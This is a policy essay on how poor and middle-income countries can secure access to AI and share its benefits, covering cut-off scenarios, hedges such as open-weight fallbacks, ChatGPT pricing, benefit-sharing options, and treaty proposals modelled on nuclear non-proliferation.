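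In the scenario called Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. Developers learn to keep their methods secret and to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the means and the motive to reserve the best systems for itself and a few friends. Middle powers do best if they control something frontier developers need, such as a step in making chips, because the United States would hesitate to cut them off. The authors think such leverage is valuable in almost every future.

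The table places the other three scenarios according to their names. The last two columns are judgements that extend the framework to poor countries.

| Scenario | Progress | Premium | For a middle power | For a poor country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Gains by putting cheap models to work before its rivals do | The kindest case, with time to build connections and train staff |
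| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Has to reorganise firms and offices quickly | Can download strong models but may lack people to use them, while attackers can download them too |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Bargains for a place in the upper tier | Waits in the lowest tier, though older models stay useful for longer |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Needs something to trade for access | Has little to trade and falls further behind each year |

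The Foundation for American Innovation points out that middle powers can gain from AI more readily because they have functioning economies and bureaucracies to apply it to. The least developed countries have less to apply it to and less to bargain with. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines much of the world's cobalt and tantalum, which electronics makers need, but most low-income countries have no comparable influence over the supply of AI.

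A country can be in two of these scenarios at once, because the premium depends on the task. It is small for Penda's clinics, larger for a nurse who works in Yoruba, and probably larger for a national response team looking for flaws in a payment system. For hacking, the premium seems to shrink quickly, since Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 in the UK tests within months. That looks more like Transform or Die than Chokepoint World. This would change if developers stopped others from copying their progress or kept their best models for internal use.

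Forethought suggests other ways for middle powers to secure access. They could host data centres for frontier developers in return for guaranteed access, buy shares in the developers, or adopt AI so widely that cutting them off becomes expensive. A country with an unreliable power grid is poorly placed to host data centres, and few poor countries have the money to buy shares. The events of June also showed a limit of relying on wide adoption. India's large market gave Anthropic a reason to keep serving it, but the decision belonged to the US government, which did not stand to lose the revenue.

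### What sovereignty could mean for a poor country

*Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) lists eight things a country would need to control to be fully independent in AI: data, software and models, computing power, connectivity, energy, education and research, cybersecurity, and arrangements for AI safety. Most countries cannot provide all of these themselves. Belli therefore defines AI sovereignty as the capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, which countries can have to different degrees.

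*You cannot download a data centre* (Sadki, 2026), which discusses health ministries, reduces the idea to being able to choose a system, leave it and judge it. Sadki thinks that most developing countries cannot own the hardware but can still control the models. Mergers in the industry could make that harder, because a supplier's new owner may have different priorities from the ministry's. The example is the chipmaker AMD's agreement in September to buy the AI company World Labs for about $8.2 billion.

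The ability to judge models is probably the cheapest of the three, and the other two depend on it. A ministry could collect a few hundred anonymous patient notes, have local physicians agree on the right response to each, and run every candidate model on them, much as the Rwandan study did. With such a test set, a ministry that lost access to GPT-4o could know within a week how much worse its second choice was. Without one, it would have to trust the supplier. Written answers are an imperfect measure of care, as Penda's results showed, but the test would at least reveal a model that was much worse than the old one.

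### Comparing the hedges

The most obvious hedge is to hold accounts with several providers. Providers charge by use, so an idle second account costs almost nothing in fees, but testing the tool with both models and keeping the software compatible costs money. A second account protects well against a price rise or the retirement of a model, but less well against government restrictions. In June the US government restricted the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a clinic with accounts at those two companies would still have depended on one government's decisions. Holding several accounts has a negligible effect on frontier risk, because both providers can still monitor and ban users.

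The ministry could also hedge by running an open-weight model on its own machines. DeepSeek R1 scored well below the hosted models in the Rwandan test, so it would be a poor permanent replacement, but it would be useful for 19 days. Vota advises African countries to run essential services on small models that nobody can switch off, and to rent frontier models for the rest on terms that let them leave. InkubaLM, from the South African company Lelapa AI, has only 400 million parameters and covers five African languages. Lelapa still rents its chips overseas, and works during Silicon Valley's night to get time on them.

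Such a fallback turns a sudden loss into a slower one that a country can plan around, as Vota points out. Small models add almost nothing to frontier risk, but a ministry that wants a fallback as good as frontier models needs the open releases that would help attackers most.

Shared regional computing is slower to build and more expensive. Africa has about 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data centre capacity. The Atlantic Council estimates that building continental capacity could take five to ten years. It warns that requiring foreign companies to host their models locally would not have stopped the June order, since US export controls generally apply to the technology and the company wherever the servers are. A centre that an African institution owns, running open-weight models, would be much harder to switch off, though it would still need American chips to replace old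 ones. If its owner vets users, it would add little to frontier risk unless someone used it to train a powerful new model.

*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes a supercomputer in India that G42, an Emirati state-owned company, agreed to build in February 2026 with a university in Abu Dhabi and the American chip company Cerebras. India gains control over the data, which Indian rules require to stay in the country, and some say in who uses the machine. But it relies on Emirati money to pay for the project, and both countries still depend on American chips. Joshi calls complete sovereignty unrealistic for most nations and recommends managing such dependence instead.

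The Emirates can choose their partners because they are rich. Chatham House observes that a country which aligns with a superpower gets advanced technology quickly without paying to develop it. The country also becomes vulnerable if the relationship worsens, and may have to accept the superpower's standards. A low-income country could align with a superpower too, but it would find it harder to negotiate terms because it has less money.

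Building a national model is the most expensive hedge. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow interviewed by Reed, estimates that a frontier model programme shared by allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, about 25 times the annual fund that Pai wants for India and 100 times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. More modest models are affordable. The Indian company Sarvam has published open models with 30 and 105 billion parameters, but they fall far short of Fable 5. Krutrim, another Indian firm, has given up building its own models and now sells cloud services.

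The Center for Global Development warns that governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy poorly. Credit guarantees are hard to account for because they cost the budget nothing at signing but a great deal if the borrowers default. Pai also proposed one of about $21 billion for cloud infrastructure, hardware and chips. In a heavily indebted country, even a small national model would use money that could otherwise pay nurses.

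| Hedge | Cost | Protection against a foreign cut-off | Effect on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several hosted providers | Low, mainly testing | Weak if all are in one country | Almost none |
| Small open-weight fallback | Low to moderate, for machines and engineers | Strong, with some loss of quality | Very low |
| Fallback near the frontier | High, for many specialised chips | Strong | High, because it depends on releases that attackers can use |
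| Regional computing | High and slow | Good for open models that local institutions run, weak for foreign hosted ones | Low if the owner vets users |
| Adapted national or language model | Moderate | Strong for the tasks it covers | Very low |
| National or allied frontier model | Up to hundreds of billions of dollars | Strong for the owners | High, since it adds a competitor at the frontier |

For most poor countries, the second and fifth rows look like the best value, combined with a hosted model for daily use. None of this would give a central bank early access to the next model like Mythos. The Atlantic Council recommends that African governments negotiate together for early access, because decisions about access are being made now and infrastructure takes years to build. Fifty-four states endorsed a joint declaration on AI in April 2025, so they already have the start of a common position.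 Indian commentators want something similar for their country. Gupta quotes Nikhil Narendran, a lawyer, who thinks India should ask for the treatment that allies get, or at least for published rules on who qualifies. Published rules would do little harm to US security, since Washington could still exclude anyone who didn't meet them.

### Whether Chinese open weights replace one dependence with another

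The Atlantic Council argues that moving to Chinese technology would replace one foreign dependency with another. It cites content controls that follow the Chinese state's interests and past allegations of hidden access in Chinese-built infrastructure. The argument holds for a ministry that calls Moonshot's API, because the Chinese company could see the ministry's data and could withdraw, reprice, alter or retire the model, and Beijing could order it to do any of these things.

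A foreign company or government cannot cut off a copy of Qwen that a ministry has downloaded and runs on its own computers. The ministry still depends on Alibaba for better versions, and its copy contains whatever Alibaba trained into it. The ministry can test for political bias and retrain the model to some extent, but a deliberately hidden flaw would be very hard to find. If the ministry runs a Chinese model on an American cloud service instead, the US government could order the cloud company to drop the model.

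The dependence is therefore smaller if the ministry has its own machines and engineers. But Jaspreet Bindra, an Indian AI consultant whom Gupta quotes, expects that the United States may see wide adoption of Chinese models as a geopolitical signal. A government that relies on American aid or security guarantees would have to weigh that.

The June order may also have made some frontier risks harder to contain. Gupta reports that Indian companies were increasingly considering GLM-5.2 and Qwen, and that those which switch are unlikely to return soon because returning would require new tests, retraining and certification. A company that moves from Fable 5 to its own copy of GLM-5.2 is no longer using a system whose provider can monitor misuse. Most such companies are harmless, and some that consider these models may not adopt them. Still, more demand gives Chinese developers a stronger reason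 to keep publishing their models.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* judges that American leadership leaves only a short and probably shrinking period to shape how AI spreads. Munga thinks Washington is already neglecting that side of the competition. If so, each abrupt cut-off reduces the influence the United States needs to persuade other countries to accept safeguards. A recall can still be worth that loss when a model is dangerous and nothing comparable is freely available. According to Anthropic, the bypass found in June met neither condition.

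## Ways of sharing AI's benefits and the risk each carries

Many countries can't build their own frontier models and have little to trade for access to those built elsewhere. They may still hope that the states and companies at the frontier will share some of the gains. In 2025, Clare and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, sorted proposals for sharing by what would be shared: the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns.

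Efforts to share AI's benefits face five possible problems. They may be unnecessary if markets spread AI without help, or nobody may be willing to pay for them. Wider access may raise the risks of misuse and of a race between developers. States may refuse to share what they consider strategic, and a donor may use what it shares to pressure the recipient. How serious each problem is depends on what is shared and why.

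### Motives, and whether anyone owes a share

Some supporters want faster growth and better services in poor countries. They also worry that countries that compete through cheap labour could lose that advantage if AI does the work. Others want self-determination, which in this field is much the same as AI sovereignty. Frontier states have geopolitical motives too, such as winning customers, allies and support for their preferred rules.

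People with different motives will choose different options. A donor who cares only about growth could be content to fund a farm chatbot that runs on an American company's servers. A ministry that wants self-determination may prefer a smaller sum to train its own engineers. An official in Washington may like the chatbot because it ties the ministry to an American supplier.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that those who control advanced technology owe the world a share of the benefits, whatever their motives. They give five arguments:

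- People have human rights to goods such as health and education, and technology is often the best feasible way to secure them.
- Anyone who can do enormous good at little cost to themselves ought to do it.
- People do not choose where they are born, yet a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country.
- AI developers draw on knowledge that people all over the world have built up over centuries.
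- The rules of the world economy bind everyone and leave many people hungry, so those who profit from the rules share the responsibility for repairing the damage.

Each argument has a weak point. The human rights argument supports sharing only until people's basic needs are met. The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that people must pay for a public good merely because they benefit from it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies do more than passively benefit, since they use public knowledge on an industrial scale to make products. They accept that inventors may deserve more than other people, but deny that inventors may keep all the benefits.

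The argument about small costs seems the most open to dispute, because frontier models are very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare the cost with the size of the possible gain, while some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to bear the cost.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not require a company to publish its strongest model. They allow restrictions on technology that can do serious harm, provided that people benefit in some other way, such as through safe tools or a share of the profits. They insist that people be able to use these benefits, so a free download would not satisfy the claim of someone in a village without electricity.

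### What a subscription costs now

Market forces might make much of this unnecessary, because companies want customers everywhere and the price of using AI of a given capability keeps falling. The price of ChatGPT is a useful test of this claim.

In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, or $240 a year. That was at least 21% of average annual income in the countries the World Bank then classed as low-income, where the average was $1,145 or less. Clare and colleagues considered regional pricing, which Netflix and Microsoft already used, but doubted that AI companies would cut prices much in poor countries. No leading developer had done so, some were reportedly already losing money, and users elsewhere could disguise their location to buy at the lowest price.

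Seven months later, OpenAI began to do something close to it. In August 2025 it launched a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, in India for 399 rupees a month, according to Inc42's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Go Free For Users In India*. In Nigeria the plan cost 7,000 naira ($4.71), according to TechCabal's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT’s cheapest plan to Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa*. By January 2026 the plan had reached 170 countries besides India, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026).

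The table shows prices as a share of $1,135, the World Bank's low-income ceiling for the year to June 2026. The Bank has since adjusted the ceiling for inflation, which changes these shares very little.

| Plan | Price per month | Cost per year | Share of the low-income ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go, Nigeria (2025) | $4.71 | $57 | 5% |
| ChatGPT Go, United States (2026) | $8 | $96 | 8% |
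| ChatGPT Plus, United States | $20 | $240 | 21% |
| Claude Pro, India, with annual billing | about $21 | $252 | 22% |
| ChatGPT Pro, top plan | $500 | $6,000 | 529% |

The cheapest paid plan in Nigeria therefore costs about a quarter of what the cheapest plan cost in January 2025. But the ceiling is the top of the low-income group, and in a country with an average income of $600, Go at the American price would cost 16% of that income. Nigeria, Kenya and India are all lower-middle-income countries, so their local prices don't show what people in the poorest countries pay.

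ChatGPT Go is also on sale in some of those countries, including Madagascar and Afghanistan. Gulf News' *ChatGPT Go launches in Philippines, Pakistan & 14 more countries* reported that one round of launches covered 16 Asian countries, and customers could pay in local currency in only five of them. Afghans had to pay in dollars.

The local-currency price of an AI service can be higher than its US price. Anthropic introduced rupee prices for Claude in 2026, starting at 2,000 rupees a month for the Pro plan, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Launches India Pricing for Claude AI Plans*. The State of AI, citing TechCrunch, puts that at roughly $21, compared with $17 in the United States. Local taxes explain part of the difference.

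The cheap ChatGPT Go plan excludes the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and use of the API, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, so a start-up could not build a clinic's software with it. The price of the most expensive plan has risen from $200 to $500 a month, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Someone who wants help with a letter or homework hardly needs either plan, because free users now get unlimited everyday text chats.

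Competition pushes prices down further. OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free for a year in India from November 2025. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* that some subscribers who tried to cancel were offered three months at 99 rupees a month. The offer could appear after they complained about the price and named Google's Gemini as their alternative. No aid agency arranged these discounts, but a company that discounts to win customers can raise its prices once it has them.

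AI use has spread quickly in some places. HapaKenya's *OpenAI launches affordable ChatGPT Go plan in Africa* (2025) cites a survey in which 42.1% of Kenyan internet users had adopted ChatGPT, the highest share in the world. That is far above the World Bank's estimate of 4.7% for lower-middle-income countries, so either Kenya is unusual or the survey reached people keener on AI than most.

Countries also differ in how much use people make of AI's capabilities. Among more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, OpenAI found that the leading ones used three times as much "thinking" capability per person as the lagging ones. Income doesn't fully explain these differences, since Vietnam and Pakistan were among the top users of OpenAI's agent tools.

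Markets therefore seem able to spread general chatbots to people who have a phone, a connection and a little money, and a donor who subsidised chatbot subscriptions would probably pay for much access that companies would have provided anyway. The case for help is stronger where there are few paying customers, as with tools for Uganda's smaller languages or for diseases of the poor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh similarly argue that markets have spread consumer AI widely but don't supply the infrastructure it needs and have historically neglected whole regions.

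### Subsidies, open models and narrow tools

A government or donor could pay part of the API fees for hospitals, schools or start-ups instead of subsidising individuals. Donors already help poorer countries buy vaccines in a similar way through Gavi, an international alliance. The Export-Import Bank of the United States financed nearly $8 million of purchases of American AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023. That is tiny by foreign aid standards, but at Penda's four cents per patient it would cover the model's fee for nearly 200 million consultations.

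Subsidies for AI software used through an API could raise growth if the software works. They do little for self-determination, because the money goes to the provider and the recipient comes to rely on its model. They also add some risk of misuse, as any API access does.

AI companies also adapt their own models to local needs. OpenAI does this through a programme called OpenAI for Countries, and is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. Estonia is a rich country with good schools, so success there would be weak evidence that the approach would work in Malawi. OpenAI would also keep control of even a well-adapted model.

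Anthropic (2026) announced partnerships in Indian education and agriculture when it opened an office in Bengaluru in February. Nearly half of Claude's use in India was for computing and mathematical tasks, so ordinary sales may miss users such as teachers and farmers. The announcement doesn't show that either group has benefited.

With open models, the developer pays for training and users pay for computers and engineers. Open models give countries more control than a subsidy does, but the danger they spread depends on how close they are to the frontier.

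Donors can also pay for narrow applications, which do one job such as tutoring or forecasting rain. One way is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product at a set price if someone makes it. For example, a donor could promise to buy a speech tool that understands Luganda well, and would pay nothing if every attempt failed. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million, about $100 million, to AI for development in Africa.

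Narrow tools had mixed results in the trials described earlier. Spending the whole $100 million on a mathematics tutor like Rori, at about $5 per student, would reach 20 million students, though reaching children without phones or teachers would surely cost more.

Narrow applications add almost no frontier risk, but they leave the recipient dependent on whoever runs the underlying model, unless a local institution can run it.

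### Computing power, people, data and methods

Sharing the means of building AI appeals most to people who want self-determination. States could create a common pool of computing power, as European countries share the cost of particle physics at CERN, or subsidise developers who rent computing power. A country that owns chips is more independent than one that rents them through the cloud, because the owner of rented chips can adjust or withdraw access.

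The risk of granting computing power depends mainly on the size of the grant. Sunbird AI's largest training run for Sunflower took eight chips about eight hours, or 64 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $192. Training GPT-4 took an estimated $78 million worth of computing power. A grant large enough for hundreds of projects like Sunflower would still be far too small to train a frontier model.

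Larger grants of computing power could help a dishonest user run or train a dangerous model. Clare and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is using shared computers to train a high-risk model. This would not catch every misuse, because an attack with an existing model needs much less computing power than training one and may be harder to distinguish from ordinary work.

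Most public computing programmes serve rich countries. The United States, Britain and the European Union have all built or funded shared machines for their own researchers. The supercomputer that an Emirati company agreed to build in India in 2026 is an exception, though India is a far more attractive partner than most developing countries. For poor countries, building a chip industry is harder still, and they may have a better chance in packaging chips or running data centres.

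Frontier states may also refuse to share chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and a government that sees them as a strategic asset will be reluctant to give many away. This matters less for language projects, which need only small grants.

Sharing technical talent means paying for university partnerships, training centres, research grants and jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency does similar work for nuclear energy, helping member states build their own expertise. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned an innovation laboratory in Nairobi as part of a $1 billion programme for Kenya. Such programmes help a country only if the people they train stay. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there, so funding good jobs at home may help more than funding courses.

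Data is cheap to share and can help a great deal where little exists. The Canadian company Cohere's Aya project collected and published text in dozens of underrepresented languages. A data trust would instead license data to developers and collect a percentage of their revenue. Radio stations in Uganda could then earn money when companies train models on their recordings, but only if the companies agree to pay. Local language data carries very little frontier risk, while detailed data about dangerous pathogens would carry a lot.

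Developers can also publish their training methods, including the code and how they adjusted the finished model. They lose a commercial advantage by doing so, and nobody can withdraw the methods once they are public. Publication mainly helps those who already have chips and data, so a wealthy rival laboratory would gain much more from a frontier company's methods than a team in Kampala would. Methods for training with less data or computing power would be more useful to poor countries, though the largest laboratories could use those too.

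Each resource is of little use without the others, and none is much use without electricity and an internet connection. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37% of people were online in 2023. In one study of the region, 47% of urban residents had internet access, compared with 12% of rural residents. Clare and colleagues recommend that frontier states start now with digital infrastructure and applications aimed at the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets on poverty, health and education. Infrastructure such as cables and phone masts would be useful even if AI brought fewer benefits than expected.

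### Paying out the profits

Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, which may have nothing to do with AI. A clinic that lacks oxygen would probably benefit more from an oxygen supply than from a chatbot.

Under the Windfall Clause, the best-known proposal for companies, an AI company would promise now to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Promising early is supposed to be easier because the company gives up money it doesn't yet have and may never earn. A trust could then pay the money directly to people.

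Experience with AI companies limiting their own profits is discouraging. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a social purpose against profit but does not require the company to give away profits above any level.

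Governments could use existing institutions to tax AI profits and spend more on aid, but voters may object. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the United Nations' aid target of 0.7% of national income. Clare and colleagues cite this record as one reason poor countries would doubt new promises.

A public body could instead buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends, an idea called an AI Growth Bond. Unlike ordinary aid, this would act as a kind of insurance, because the fund would grow with the harm if AI made companies much richer by replacing workers. But recipients could become less willing to support limits on AI companies, since limits might reduce their income. Shares could in theory bring votes as well as dividends, but a small holding would give poor countries very little control over what a company builds.

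Companies, states and charities could contribute to one global fund. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund for AI, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. A single fund would spare each donor from designing its own programme, but members would have to agree on who gets how much, and whether to pay governments or individuals.

A fund would have to be very large for its payments to matter as income. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. If a fund divided $10 billion a year equally among them, each would get about $14. At $1 trillion a year, each would get about $1,430, which would change their lives, but no AI company earns anything like that. For now, a fund would do more good by spending $10 billion on electricity, vaccines or schools than by dividing it among so many people.

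### Whether safe gifts leave countries dependent

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence above. "Danger" means how far an option spreads abilities that could cause severe harm.

| Option | Who would pay | Effect on growth | Effect on self-determination | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | States, donors, cloud companies | Good with skilled users | High if the country owns the chips, lower if it rents | Low for small grants, high for very large ones |
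| Technical training and jobs | Donors, companies, universities | Slow but lasting | High if people stay | Low |
| Local data | Donors, or developers through licences | Good for neglected languages | High | Very low, except for sensitive scientific data |
| Training methods | Developers, through lost advantage | Small without chips | Moderate | High at the frontier |
| Subsidised API access | States, donors | Good if the software works | Low | Moderate, but the provider can intervene |
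| Regional pricing | Companies or richer customers | Modest | Low | Low for the cheaper models |
| Open models | Developers, then users for machines | Good with engineers | High | Low for small models, high near the frontier |
| Narrow applications | Donors, states | Depends on the tool | Low, unless a local institution runs it | Very low |
| Cash transfers | Companies, taxpayers | Direct, but small at present | Little change in who controls AI | Almost none |
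| Equity stakes | Public funds | Large only if AI profits become large | Low | Almost none |
| Global fund | Companies, states, charities | Depends on its size and spending | Depends on who runs it | Depends on what it buys |

Sharing money and narrow applications seems safe but leaves countries dependent on foreign models. Sharing open weights and computing power seems to reduce that dependence but also to spread dangerous abilities.

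A central bank can have its own copy of a frontier model as strong as Mythos 5 only if somebody publishes or transfers the weights, and a thief could then copy them too. No safe option gives the bank the same independence.

The trade-off between giving recipients control and limiting misuse mostly disappears further from the frontier. Sunflower gave Ugandan developers a model that they control and that is of very little use to an attacker. Training engineers and collecting language data have the same advantages. Rented computing power can have both disadvantages, since the owner can withdraw it and a dishonest user can misuse it before then.

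Cash only partly fits the pattern, because a ministry can spend it on its own engineers. The ministry could also spend it on a frontier data centre, but a government with enough money for that could build one without a benefit-sharing scheme.

For most development uses of AI, the choice is easier than it looks. It is harder for a country that wants the best drug discovery or cyber defence, which will probably have to accept a hosted model.

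### When a gift becomes pressure

Clare and colleagues describe one way benefit sharing could become coercive. A government restricts exports of a technology that companies would otherwise have sold abroad, then offers to ease the restriction for countries that sign an agreement on its terms. These countries seem to gain, but they would have been better off if the government had done nothing. This suggests judging any deal against what the country would have had without the giver's interference. A condition attached to a real gift is easier to defend, since the country can refuse and be no worse off.

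An arrangement that benefits a country at first can also become harmful over time. Once the country's tax office relies on free use of a foreign model, the provider's government could threaten to withdraw access unless the country changed its vote at the United Nations or dropped a rival supplier. The United States demanded nothing from the countries affected when it cut off Fable 5 in June 2026, so that was not coercion.

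Safety conditions are harder to judge than commercial ones. A commercial condition, such as a duty to use only the donor's cloud service, is easier to reject because it protects nobody from harm. A donor could also require monitoring features in the chips it shares, which would help detect someone training a dangerous model but would also let the donor watch a ministry's legitimate work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty raises the same difficulty. States without nuclear weapons accepted limits that improved everyone's security but preserved an inequality that many of them increasingly resent.

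Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect sharing to strengthen the United States and China unless poorer countries organise. They see it as soft-power rivalry, like foreign aid. Earlier schemes give them reason to doubt that poorer countries will benefit much. Developing countries have supplied genetic material for research on pandemic products but usually received little of the benefit. The United Nations declared that outer space should benefit all humankind, but poorer countries still gain little from space technology.

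They suggest that India could lead, because AI companies want its enormous market. Later events partly support this. India got ChatGPT Go before any other country and had some access to Mythos, but its market did not protect it from the June order. A country like Malawi would have far less influence on its own.

Recipients can protect themselves by preferring aid that the giver cannot take back. Trained people, local data, downloaded weights and money already paid remain useful after a dispute, while API credits and rented chips don't. Providers of the strongest models will insist on being able to cut customers off, but a ministry could ask for a contract that requires notice before any suspension except for misuse, though this would not bind the provider's government.

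## Trading shared benefits for limits on frontier AI

A ministry's contract with an AI company cannot bind the company's government, but a treaty could. Several researchers have proposed agreements that would give countries access to AI, computing power or money in return for accepting safety rules or giving up dangerous AI development. Governments have not yet signed one, so the best evidence on how it might work comes from the proposals and from older treaties based on a similar exchange.

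### Chips in return for safety rules

In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States would promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes something similar for AI, led by the United States and its allies.

Members would hold frontier developers on their territory to common safety standards. The countries that gain most from AI would pay for programmes that spread the benefits, especially to poorer members. All members would keep high-risk models, and the chips needed to build them, away from countries outside the agreement. O'Keefe intends the shared benefits to compensate countries for following the rules, and the export limits to stop outsiders from undercutting those rules. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of frontier hardware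 and software. The threat is serious because the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe account for over 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

Most poor countries would give up very little by accepting the safety rules, because they have no frontier developers to regulate and models without dangerous capabilities, such as Sunflower, would fall outside the agreement. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to say what kinds of sharing they would find attractive, such as cash or subsidised access.

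Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, follows the nuclear model more closely. An International AI Agency would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by setting standards, monitoring compliance and promoting access. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later became compliant could buy them again. Belfield estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are this advanced, so the agreement would not affect ordinary computers or small AI projects.

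Advanced chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a country cannot escape the agreement by stockpiling them. But the threat of losing access to chips mainly affects countries that buy them in bulk. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent it. Malawi buys almost no advanced chips now, so its reason to join would depend on what the agency's sharing programme delivered.

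Chip access is also an odd benefit, because a country that once bought chips freely and now needs a certificate has gained nothing. Clare and colleagues warn about this kind of deal. Belfield answers that American export controls already exist and will probably stay, so an agreement at least gives excluded countries a way to regain access.

The United States has tried to sort countries without such a bargain. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a rule on chips and the storage of advanced model weights that divided countries into close allies, those under arms embargoes and a large group in between. The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect.

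### Hosted access or licensed copies

O'Keefe worries that a country could collect its share of the benefits and then leave the agreement, keeping the computers and model weights it received. Hosted access avoids this because the provider can cut off a country that breaks the agreement, but it doesn't protect the country if the provider's side breaks the agreement first.

Members could instead transfer weights to licensed institutions, such as a central bank or a ministry, that agree to guard them. No foreign government could switch off such a copy, but thieves might steal it, or the institution's own government might order it to hand the copy over. Belfield notes that in 2024 no AI company met the security level that would probably stop a cybercrime syndicate. A ministry is unlikely to do better, so licensed transfer seems sensible only for models whose theft would do little harm, and publishing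 the weights of those models is simpler.

### A treaty that would halt the frontier

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers human extinction a likely result of building AI far smarter than people. Their draft agreement would stop work towards such systems, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

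The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. It also restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable, but exempts specific applications such as self-driving cars. Countries that join could get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stay out would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions.

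Sunbird AI could probably carry on much as before. Its largest training run for Sunflower took 64 chip-hours. If each chip did 10^15 operations a second, the run came to about 2.3 × 10^20 operations, or 2% of the amount that would need approval. The eight chips it used are also within the draft's limit of 16 high-end chips outside monitored facilities. A ministry that wanted its own copy of Kimi K3, which needs at least 64 such chips, would have to run it in a monitored facility.

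The base models that Sunbird AI relies on are a harder case. Training DeepSeek R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the limit would stop anyone from training another model on that scale. Better methods have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match R1 within the limit after about 15 months, which is why Scher and colleagues restrict research as well as training. But the same progress makes good models cheap enough for poor countries, so a treaty that stopped it would slow the fall in prices.

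*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists delayed benefits among the costs of a halt. For most clinics and farms, this cost would probably be small in the first few years. The draft's larger weakness for poor countries is that it offers little sharing of benefits. Its preamble aims "to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, which does little for low-income countries, where few people use AI yet.

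A treaty that halted frontier AI development and also paid to spread existing models would be much better for these countries, because clinics without any AI have far more to gain than clinics waiting for a newer model. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for even the version they propose.

### What the nuclear bargain delivered

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, allows only five states to have nuclear weapons: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, treats this inequality as central to the treaty. In exchange, the preamble says that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology "should be available for peaceful purposes to all Parties to the Treaty". The older IAEA statute likewise directs the agency to "accelerate and enlarge"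 the contribution of atomic energy to health and prosperity. Neither text sets an amount that anyone must provide.

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme trains specialists and supplies equipment for uses such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. But the programme relies mainly on voluntary contributions, while members must pay for inspections through the regular budget. Developing countries have complained for decades that they cannot count on the money. O'Keefe acknowledges that some of them think such programmes have fallen well short of their promises.

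They have also complained about export limits. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear explosive using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries responded by coordinating tighter export controls. India's test is a good example of the defection O'Keefe fears, but the tighter rules also applied to countries that had kept their promises. The five nuclear states promised to negotiate disarmament, but more than 50 years later all five still have their weapons.

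Yet the treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. If so many countries stayed in despite disappointing benefits, most probably valued their neighbours' restraint more than the technical help. An AI agreement might therefore attract poor countries even if the shared benefits were modest, if they believed it protected them from pandemics and cyberattacks.

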